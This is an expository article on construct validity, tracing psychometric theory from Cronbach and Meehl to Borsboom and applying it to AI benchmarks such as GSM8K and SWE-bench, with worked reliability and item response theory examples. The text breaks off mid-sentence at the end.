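# Construct validity of measured proxies in psychometrics and machine learning evaluation

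## Hidden quantities, proxies and scores

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the hidden attribute it is used to measure. The idea comes from psychometrics, the design and study of tests for attributes such as intelligence, personality and anxiety. Psychologists cannot observe these attributes directly, so they ask people questions, turn the answers into a score and treat the score as evidence. Researchers do much the same to evaluate how well an AI system reasons or writes software. They give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and infer an ability from the results.

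People can easily forget that going from a score to a capability is an inference. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2025) add in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

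### The basic terms

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Because AI systems now take tests too, the definition must cover all respondents, meaning whoever or whatever answers. Items are the individual questions, tasks or trials in a test. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, usually a total or an average over the items.

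*A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire. Patients report how often in the past two weeks they had problems such as trouble relaxing or being unable to stop worrying, and each answer is scored from 0 to 3. In this example, the construct is anxiety, the respondent is the patient, and the proxy is the total score, which runs from 0 to 21.

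A common proxy for coding ability is the share of tasks that an AI agent solves on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from several software repositories. The respondent is a language model together with its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around it. The construct is vague, because "coding ability" could mean skill at tasks like these 500 or skill at all the work a programmer does.

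Statisticians connect answers to a construct with a measurement model, which is a statistical model of how the answers depend on an unobserved quantity called the latent variable. The oldest approach, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly every AI benchmark tacitly relies on it by reporting an average. Item response theory models each item separately, giving the probability of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. In both approaches, the latent variable is a term in an equation that stands for whatever produces the regularities the equation describes, which may not be what a label such as "anxiety" or "ability" suggests.

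An estimate is a number computed from the available data. The estimand is the quantity that the estimate would approach with unlimited data, whether or not that quantity is the construct. It depends on what kind of data is added. Suppose an agent solves 396 of 500 coding tasks. Running it repeatedly on those tasks would reveal its success rate on those 500, while running it on more and more new tasks from the same source would reveal its success rate on tasks of that kind. These are different quantities, and neither is by definition coding ability.

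### From construct to claim

Put in order, the terms form a chain.

| | Anxiety | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | How anxious the patient is | How well the agent can program |
| Estimand | The patient's average GAD-7 total over endless repetitions | The agent's success rate on the benchmark's mix of tasks |
| Estimate | The total on one completed questionnaire | 0.792 on 500 tasks |
| Claim | "This patient probably has an anxiety disorder" | "This agent is the better programmer" |

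An estimand can be the wrong quantity for the construct it is meant to represent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, locate construct validity at this link between construct and estimand, loosely treating it as a property of the estimand. Their example is the "time horizon" that METR, a research non-profit, publishes for AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by the time a human professional needs, that a system completes with 50% probability. The estimate for GPT-4 is 4 minutes. Readers tend to take the time horizon as a measure of software development capability in general. Whether they should depends on how human time relates to difficulty for an AI, and more testing on the same kind of task can't answer that.

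A marking rule can also change what a test measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a similar chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A system that reasons correctly but writes its answer in the wrong form can fail such a match. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a specific output format, which can be a difficulty in its own right. The choice of marker can also affect which system ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reports that on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for AI agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts label the results, but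 GPT-4o ranks first when an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels them.

An estimate can be inaccurate even when the estimand is well chosen, because there are too few items or because the measurement model has the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a curve that could bend instead of METR's straight line. They kept the same definition of a time horizon, but some of their estimates fell outside the 95% confidence intervals on METR's plot.

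People overreach in going from an estimate to a claim. Huang's running example is a pair of top submissions to SWE-bench with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, a difference of two tasks in 500. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, only 5 had a stable winner once Huang allowed for uncertainty and required a lead of at least 2 percentage points. A claim can also be broader than what the study estimated, as when someone credits the language model alone with a score that the model and its scaffold achieved together.

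The GAD-7 shows the same problem with a medical decision. Spitzer and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 965 patients. Of those who had generalized anxiety disorder, 89% scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, and of those who did not, 82% scored below 10. The questionnaire is good for screening, but because the disorder was uncommon in the sample, only 29% of the patients who scored 10 or more had it. A score of 10 is therefore not enough to conclude that a patient probably has the disorder.

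Researchers often fail to show that a proxy measures the hidden quantity, or to report how uncertain its scores are. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why a reliable score can still miss

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random noise. High reliability is easy to mistake for validity, and a small artificial example shows how far apart they can be. Let a score on a mathematics test be

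$$X = 0.7C + 0.6N + E$$

where $C$ is mathematical ability, the construct, and $N$ is a nuisance factor, a stable influence on scores other than the construct. Skill at taking tests will do. $E$ is noise, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. $C$ and $N$ each have a variance of 1, $E$ has a variance of 0.15, and all three are independent. The variance of the score is then $0.49 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 1$.

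Only the last term is noise, so the reliability is 0.85, a figure that most test developers would be happy to print. The correlation of the score with mathematical ability is 0.70. Squaring that gives 0.49, so slightly less than half of the variation in scores comes from the thing the test is for. (Anyone who admits the top scorers is therefore selecting partly for test-taking skill.)

Suppose the developers try to improve matters by retesting. Each pupil brings the same $C$ and the same $N$ to every sitting, and only $E$ changes. Two sittings correlate at $0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85$, so the nuisance factor counts towards the agreement just as the construct does. If the developers average $k$ sittings, the noise variance falls to $0.15/k$ and nothing else moves:

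$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.15/k}, \qquad \text{correlation with } C = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.85 + 0.15/k}}$$

With four sittings, the reliability is 0.96 and the correlation with ability is 0.74. With ten, they are 0.98 and 0.75. The correlation never exceeds 0.76, however many sittings are added, because the average converges to the estimand, $0.7C + 0.6N$. Adding more items of the same kind has the same effect, as long as scores on the new items depend on test-taking skill as much as scores on the old ones did.

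The scores of AI systems also depend on nuisance factors $N$. Jo and Wilson write a system's result on an item as its capability plus noise plus several systematic shifts, which come from the phrasing of the question, settings such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the output), and surrounding context such as the system prompt. Rerunning the benchmark averages out the noise but not the shifts. A shift becomes a nuisance factor when it affects some systems more than others. If it were exactly the same size for every system, it would not change their ranking.

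METR's data illustrate how little information reruns can add. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI system on one task would be all successes or all failures if the runs were independent given the system and the time the task takes a human. The actual figure was 83%. New tasks would average out the quirks of individual tasks, which reruns cannot do, but they would not reduce an influence shared by the whole collection.

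Measuring the construct in a different way does help. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as the agreement between attempts by maximally different ones. Suppose teachers also rate the pupils' mathematical ability, and the ratings have the same structure as $X$ but a different nuisance factor, such as how well the teacher likes the pupil. Test and ratings then correlate at only 0.49, compared with 0.85 for two sittings of the test. Yet the average of one test and one rating correlates at 0.81 with ability, which is higher than averaging any number of test sittings could achieve.

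We cannot observe $N$ directly in real scores. For the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues found an internal consistency of 0.92 (a reliability estimate based on how closely the items agree) and a retest reliability of 0.83. The total score correlated about as strongly with a depression scale (0.75) as with two other anxiety scales (0.72 and 0.74). This may reflect a nuisance factor, perhaps a general readiness to report distress on questionnaires, or it may be because anxiety and depression really do occur together, as clinicians have long known. The reliability figures would look the same under either explanation. Spitzer and colleagues did have some evidence that the anxiety and depression scales are not interchangeable. A factor analysis, which groups items by how they vary together, separated the anxiety items from the depression items, and 99 of the 169 patients with high anxiety scores did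 not have high depression scores.

### What noise does to correlations

Much of the evidence about validity consists of correlations between scores, and noise distorts these correlations. If the errors in two scores are independent of each other and of everything else, they increase both standard deviations without changing the covariance. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so it shrinks. This effect is called attenuation, and the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it. Recruiting more respondents makes the estimate of the observed correlation more precise but does not remove the attenuation.

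The effect also appears in real data. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers discarded part of the data from pairs of tasks to lower each task's reliability to a chosen level, and repeated the procedure 1000 times. When reliability was low, the observed correlations tended to be lower than the true ones.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction that reverses the shrinkage:

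$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. An observed correlation of 0.60 between scores with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 becomes $0.60/\sqrt{0.60}$, or about 0.77.

The correction divides by a small number when scores are unreliable, so it magnifies any error in the observed correlation. A simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* used values realistic for laboratory tests of how well people suppress unwanted responses. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

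A more basic limit would remain even if we knew the reliabilities exactly, because the correction removes $E$ but not $N$. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) opposes routine use of the correction in testing theories, partly on the ground that corrected correlations are not correlations between constructs. In the mathematics example, the test and the teachers' ratings measure the same ability, so the correlation between their constructs is 1, but the correction raises the observed 0.49 only to 0.58. Now suppose that a history test has the same structure and that historical ability is unrelated to mathematical ability. If test-taking skill affects both tests, they correlate at 0.36, and the correction raises this to 0.42, although the correlation between the constructs is zero.

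How well an analysis estimates the parameter of its model is therefore a separate question from whether that parameter is the construct. With enough data, the mathematics test would give each pupil's value of $0.7C + 0.6N$ to any precision, but that value would still correlate only 0.76 with mathematical ability.

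## What it means for a score to be valid

In the artificial example, the equation shows that the mathematics test correlates at 0.70 with mathematical ability. Real tests have no such equation, and nobody has a list of true abilities to compare with the scores. Psychologists have therefore argued since the 1950s about what "valid" can mean and what evidence would justify calling a test valid. The GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems for language models, illustrate how their answers differ.

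### When no outside standard is good enough

Testers traditionally validated a test against a criterion, an outside measurement that they accepted as the standard. For example, an employer who has applicants arrange wooden blocks may care only whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Some tests need no criterion because their items sample the very thing being measured, as when a teacher systematically picks spelling words from the list that the class had to learn.

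Anxiety fits neither pattern, because no single behaviour settles whether someone is anxious and nobody can list all the anxious behaviours that a questionnaire ought to sample. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for cases like this, where testers accept no criterion or body of content as fully adequate. A psychiatrist's opinion, which might be used as the criterion, is itself a measurement. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. The same doubt applies to the clinical interviews behind the GAD-7's accuracy figures, although clinicians have good reason to trust an interview more than a seven-item questionnaire.

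Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is to look at a whole pattern of results. They invented a test, X, as a supposed measure of proneness to anxiety, and gave it these correlations:

| Other measure | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Sweating of the palms when a student hears of failing a psychology exam | .50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness | .45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks | .55 |
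| Taylor Anxiety Scale, an existing questionnaire | .68 |
| Social class, vocational aim and value orientation | negligible |

The correlation with sweating shows little by itself. Ambitious students would also sweat on hearing that they had failed, so X might measure academic aspiration instead. But then the scores should also correlate with students' vocational aims and social class, and they do not. The average score also falls, as it should, from patients with an anxiety state to patients with depression, then to people without a diagnosis, and then to psychopaths. Although each result has other possible explanations, few of them account for all the results.

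A theory of anxiety ties the results together. Cronbach and Meehl called the interlocking laws of such a theory a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). Some of the laws relate constructs to one another, and others relate constructs to what people can observe. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a researcher validates a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

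In psychology the network is often only roughly specified, as Cronbach and Meehl admitted. One scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, was originally designed to identify psychopathic patients. Professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone also turned out to score high on it. Clinicians who knew the questionnaire would have guessed both results, but they would have struggled to write one description of behaviour that covers both groups.

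People can even come to trust a test more than the standard they first judged it by. The idea of temperature came from how hot objects feel, and people first trusted the thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. But observers also agreed well on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had an almost linear relation to the pressure of a gas. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of tiny particles, accounted for the mercury's expansion as well, and by then people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch.

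Cronbach and Meehl described the same change in intelligence testing. People first accepted the Binet scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back. This was a bolder step than trusting the thermometer, because psychologists had no theory that explained test scores the way kinetic theory explains temperature.

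How a correlation bears on a test's validity depends on the theory of what the test measures. The GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, has a correlation of 0.75 with a depression scale, which would be strong evidence against its validity if anxiety and depression were unrelated. Since they often occur together, a good measure of anxiety should correlate somewhat with depression, but no theory of anxiety is precise enough to predict whether the correlation should be 0.75 or 0.45.

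Theories of mathematical reasoning in language models are even less developed. Most of them would at least imply that a model that solves the GSM8K problems by reasoning will do about as well on new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues note that models performed significantly worse on a set of such problems. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Bean and colleagues suspect contamination, in which the training data included GSM8K questions, which would have made the original scores too high. Another researcher might instead revise the theory, perhaps by supposing that reasoning in language models depends on familiar wording. Cronbach and Meehl would then require new data to test the revision.

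Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate what share of the variance in scores comes from the construct (0.49 in the artificial example), rather than declare a test "valid" or "invalid", and they showed how to put bounds on that share. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, suggesting that at least $0.60^2$, or 36%, of the variance does come from creativity. The share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

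The lower bound is unreliable, as Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged, because the test and the puzzle may both depend on something irrelevant to the construct. In the artificial example, a history test and a mathematics test correlated at 0.36 only because both depended on test-taking skill. The same reasoning would imply that historical ability accounts for at least 13% of the variance in mathematics scores, when it accounts for none.

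### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four kinds of validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated the other three as part of it, because evidence about a test's content or its predictions also helps show what the scores mean. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. The judgement applies to an interpretation, so one interpretation of a test's scores can be sound and another unsound.

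Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test misses part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is the variation that nuisance factors add to scores, as the term $0.6N$ does in the artificial example. A nuisance factor can make a test too hard for some respondents, such as poor readers who know chemistry but cannot follow the questions. It can also make a test too easy for others, such as pupils who already know the passage in a comprehension exercise.

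Both threats apply to the GAD-7. It has no item about avoiding feared situations, which matters if "anxiety" is meant to include phobias, and a new parent may have trouble relaxing for reasons that have little to do with anxiety. In mathematics benchmarks, underrepresentation can come from the choice of numbers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition exam taken without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model could score well without being able to handle harder arithmetic. In GSM8K, irrelevant variance can come from arithmetic slips and from contamination, which helps a model just as a familiar passage helps a pupil.

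People can disagree about what is irrelevant to a construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which arguably has no place in a measure of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power" as the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics defined it. GSM8K raises the same problem, because its creators attribute the difficulty of its questions to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Reading belongs to the construct if the claim is that a model can solve word problems, but it is a nuisance factor if the claim is about logical reasoning alone. Data can't settle which claim the benchmark should support, so whoever builds it has to say what it is for.

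Messick also brought the social consequences of testing into validity, which remains contentious. He thought harmful consequences count against a test's validity only when a flaw in the test causes them. A science exam is at fault if pupils fail because they cannot read the questions, but if they fail because nobody taught them science, the scores may be accurate and the problem is one of social policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it for a given purpose.

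The two aims can conflict. Borsboom's 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, compares measuring extraversion with predicting who will join in group discussions. To measure extraversion, a tester wants items that correlate with one another, since the same attribute should produce the answers to all of them. Items that hardly correlate are better for prediction because each one can add new information. Improving the test for one purpose therefore tends to make it worse for the other, and a single overall judgement provides no way to weigh the gain against the loss.

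### From score to decision

The testing theorist Michael Kane kept Messick's concern with interpretation and use but tried to make validation more manageable. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes his method as two steps. The tester first writes down the intended interpretation and use of the score, including every inference from score to decision, and then judges how well the evidence supports those inferences.

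The evidence needed to support an interpretation of a score depends on how much the interpretation claims. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) gives the example of a teacher who writes 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If the marks are interpreted only as achievement in that course, it may be enough to check that the questions match the course objectives, or that the results would generalise to other questions of the kind. A broader interpretation would need much stronger evidence.

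For the GAD-7, the chain of inferences might be that patients' answers reflect their symptoms over the past two weeks, that patients who score 10 or more are more likely than others to have generalized anxiety disorder, and that a doctor should therefore interview them. The figures from Spitzer and colleagues support this. They don't support concluding that a doctor should diagnose the disorder in these patients, because most of the high scorers did not have it. With Kane's method, we can accept one use of a score and reject another without calling the questionnaire itself valid or invalid.

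How much evidence a researcher needs to interpret a GSM8K score depends on the claim. To claim that a model solved a certain share of the problems, the researcher needs little beyond correct marking. To claim that it would solve a similar share of new problems, the researcher also needs evidence that the test problems are a representative sample and that the model did not see them in training. To conclude that the model can reason mathematically, the researcher also needs evidence that the problems cannot be solved without reasoning and that the result carries over to other kinds of mathematics.

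The method depends on someone noticing every assumption. Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick pointed out that none of them dealt with the use of a total score, which can hide a student's ignorance of some algebra skills behind strength in others.

In *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, Borsboom and Markus (2013) raise a more philosophical objection to defining validity as how well the evidence supports an interpretation. Eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence for interpreting their results as measurements of phlogiston, a substance they believed burning materials gave off. Under this definition, their measurements were valid, even though phlogiston does not exist and so they cannot have measured it.

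### Cause and correlation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Messick had allowed that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality, but Borsboom did not see how anyone could measure such a construct.

Borsboom's thesis argues for this definition with examples in which correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for measurement. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and the distance to it, but someone who measures the loudness has not measured the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet bathroom scales do not measure height. But a metre stick works well for measuring a batch of equally long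 rods, even though its readings cannot correlate with a length that does not vary.

Borsboom also objects that test scores can fit the nomological network without showing which attribute the test measures. Suppose that, according to the theory, intelligent people have more general knowledge and commit fewer crimes. IQ scores correlate at 0.5 with a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, so the results match the network. But many other attributes, such as years of schooling, are related to knowledge and crime in the same way, and the test could be measuring any of them. A much more detailed theory might single out one attribute, but psychology has no such theory.

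Under the causal definition, validity is a yes-or-no matter, because an attribute either affects the scores or does not. Even an unreliable test can be valid. A test is valid for every attribute that affects its scores. Borsboom accepts that IQ tests are also valid for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability, and expects testers to hold those constant when they want to measure intelligence. The artificial mathematics test is equally valid for mathematical ability and test-taking skill, and it would still be valid for mathematical ability if the coefficient of $C$ fell from 0.7 to 0.01. How well a test measures an attribute is therefore a separate question, and in practice often the more important one.

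The GAD-7 passes the causal test fairly easily. Patients differ in how anxious they are, and it would be odd if this had no effect on which boxes they tick. GSM8K is a harder case because a single attribute called mathematical reasoning may or may not cause the differences in how many problems language models solve. If the score simply adds up several skills, it is closer to what Borsboom calls an index. His example is socio-economic status, which researchers construct from variables such as salary, education and neighbourhood. Status in this sense summarizes people's salaries and schooling rather than causing them, so an index is judged by whether it is useful. Correlations among the items do not show whether a score is a measurement or an index, because several causal structures can produce them.

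Defenders of the network can answer the thunder example. Cronbach and Meehl never rested validity on one correlation, as Borsboom grants, and they thought an experimental intervention between two tests was more informative than a simple retest. Shutting a soundproof window reduces the noise of the storm without dimming the flash, and including results like that in the network would distinguish the two. Cronbach and Meehl's leading question, "What constructs account for variance in test performance?", also sounds rather causal.

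Kane's *In Praise of Pluralism* (2006), a comment on a later essay by Borsboom, contains two replies. Kane accepted the causal interpretation of scores, but only as one kind of interpretation among several. He also argued that when a metal bar in Paris defined the metre, that definition was adequate for its time without any theory of how length causes readings.

He also replied that researchers can usually explain how an attribute produces answers only towards the end of a research programme. At the start they have a set of tasks that seem relevant and perhaps an item response model. Fitting the model gives them a scale, but the scale gets its meaning from the tasks, and naming it "intelligence" does not make it a cause of anything. If they want to predict performance elsewhere, they have to check the predictions, which requires the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described.

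Borsboom's thesis answers part of this reply by separating validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. With this distinction, the accounts conflict less than the debate suggests. The causal definition states what must be true of the GAD-7 for it to be valid, and networks and arguments are ways of finding out whether it is true. The phlogiston example is a good reason to keep validity and validation separate. But knowing only that the test is valid is little help to a doctor reading a patient's score, who also needs to know how much of the score reflects anxiety and which decisions it can support.

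### Benchmarks as measurements

These ideas reached machine learning partly through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that many harms of automated decisions come from a mismatch between a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the data used to measure it. A court wants to know about future crimes, but the records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Jacobs and Wallach also treated fairness itself as a construct whose meaning people disagree about.

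In the same year, Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised the use of benchmarks as tests of general ability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Each is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, so a high score cannot establish a general ability to see or understand language. In Messick's terms, general ability is so broad a construct that any test will underrepresent it.

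Two papers from 2025 turned such criticism into procedures. Wallach and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. For GSM8K, these would be the everyday idea of mathematical reasoning, a definition such as "solving problems that take several steps", the problems with their marking rule, and the marks. Evaluators often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to tell whether a disagreement about a result is about the model or about what "reasoning" means. Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim that a score is meant to support, much as Kane does. A score on a mathematics benchmark may be good evidence that a model can solve test problems but poor evidence that it can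 reason in general.

Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark designers follow such advice. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

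Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. About half of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, but that count is generous because it includes papers whose authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Cronbach and Meehl thought nobody could defend a claim of construct validity without data. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their results with a similar benchmark, and only 32.4% compared them with human performance. Statistical tests were even less common.

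These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, or anything since 2024.

Bean and colleagues drew up eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
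|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The scope is clear, but the creators do not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | The creators gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Use a representative set of items | The writers worked from varied prompts; reworded versions of the questions would be a useful addition |
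| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problem does not arise, because the creators started from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | The benchmark lacks a reserve of unpublished problems |
| Compare models statistically | The creators report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The creators did not, though later researchers did |
| Justify construct validity | The creators compare GSM8K with earlier problem sets but do not explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

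Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, and that anyone who cites it as evidence of logical reasoning should explain the connection more clearly. Their recommendations do not address Borsboom's question of whether a single attribute underlies the score. In 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the phenomenon being measured was defined as a composite of several abilities. They advise measuring those abilities separately, since an average over them is an index in Borsboom's sense. To treat the answers as evidence of one underlying ability, researchers have to state how the chance of a correct answer depends on that ability, and then test whether the answers fit that relationship.

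## How a measurement model turns answers into an estimate

A measurement model starts from a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. If answers are scored right or wrong, each cell holds a 1 or a 0. The model adds an unobserved number for each respondent, usually written $\theta$, and a formula for how the scores depend on it. The estimate of $\theta$ and its error both follow from that formula.

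### From a straight line to a curve

The linear factor model is for marks that can take any value, such as essay scores:

$$X_j = d_j + a_j\theta + E_j$$

Here $X_j$ is the mark on item $j$, $d_j$ is the average mark, and $E_j$ is noise, independent from item to item. The loading $a_j$ is how much the mark rises when $\theta$ rises by one unit. The artificial mathematics test, $0.7C + 0.6N + E$, is one equation of such a model, with two factors instead of one.

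Nobody observes $\theta$, but the loadings can be calculated from the correlations between the marks. If $\theta$ and the marks all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If test 1 correlates at 0.56 with test 2 and at 0.48 with test 3, and tests 2 and 3 correlate at 0.42, then $a_1^2 = 0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$. The first loading is therefore 0.8, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. Two tests would not be enough, because they give only one correlation for two unknown loadings.

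A straight line does not suit right and wrong answers, since it eventually predicts a chance of success above 1. Item response theory (IRT) replaces it with an S-shaped curve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, explain how the two are related. If a hidden performance on each item follows the linear factor model, and the respondent succeeds whenever that performance passes a threshold, the chance of success follows such a curve. Most analysts use the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and a simpler formula. The Rasch model is the plainest version:

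$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_j)}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering item $j$ correctly. The chance is 73% for a respondent one unit above $b_j$ and 27% for one a unit below.

The two-parameter model (2PL) replaces $\theta - b_j$ with $a_j(\theta - b_j)$, where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates respondents just above its difficulty from those just below. A respondent one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if the discrimination is 2 but only 62% if it is 0.5. Discrimination varies widely in practice. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the 2PL separately to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The average discrimination was 1.93 for high school government and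 politics. It was 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had zero discrimination, so the mathematics questions did little to separate the language models in that dataset.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor $c_j$ for guessing:

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + \frac{1 - c_j}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

For a question with four options, $c_j$ might be about 0.25, and a respondent whose ability equals the difficulty then answers correctly 62.5% of the time. Setting $c_j = 0$ reduces the model to the 2PL, and also setting $a_j = 1$ gives the Rasch model. The floor $c_j$ is hard to estimate because only the answers of respondents far below an item's difficulty show where it lies. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that the 3PL typically needs larger samples for stable results.

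All of these models assume local independence, which means that among respondents of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more or less likely. When this assumption holds, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of the separate answers. Questions about the same reading passage can easily violate it.

### Two right answers out of three

Take a Rasch test of three questions with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. A respondent answers the two easier ones correctly and misses the hardest. For any candidate ability, the model gives the probability of exactly this pattern:

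| Candidate ability | First right | Second right | Third wrong | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the observed pattern of answers most probable. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Here the estimate is about $\theta = 0.80$, where the three chances of success add up to 2 ($0.86 + 0.69 + 0.45$).

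The estimate is the same whichever two answers were right. Someone who missed the easiest question and solved the other two would also get an estimate of 0.80. That pattern is 0.14 times as probable as the original pattern at every ability, so the peak is at the same ability.

In the 2PL, the estimate depends on which items a respondent answers correctly, because each answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Suppose three items have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. A respondent who misses only the first gets an estimate of 1.35, while one who misses only the third gets −0.19. Jo and Wilson point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. An evaluator who switches from accuracy to the 2PL changes both the estimand and the calculation.

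If a respondent gets everything right, there is no maximum likelihood estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more probable. Analysts often solve this by assuming a distribution of abilities beforehand. If they assume a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a respondent who gets all three answers right has an estimated ability of 0.93. The same assumption lowers the estimate for two right answers from 0.80 to 0.30. On such a short test, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

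### How the items produce the error

An answer is most informative when its outcome is least certain. For the 2PL, the information that an item gives about a respondent is

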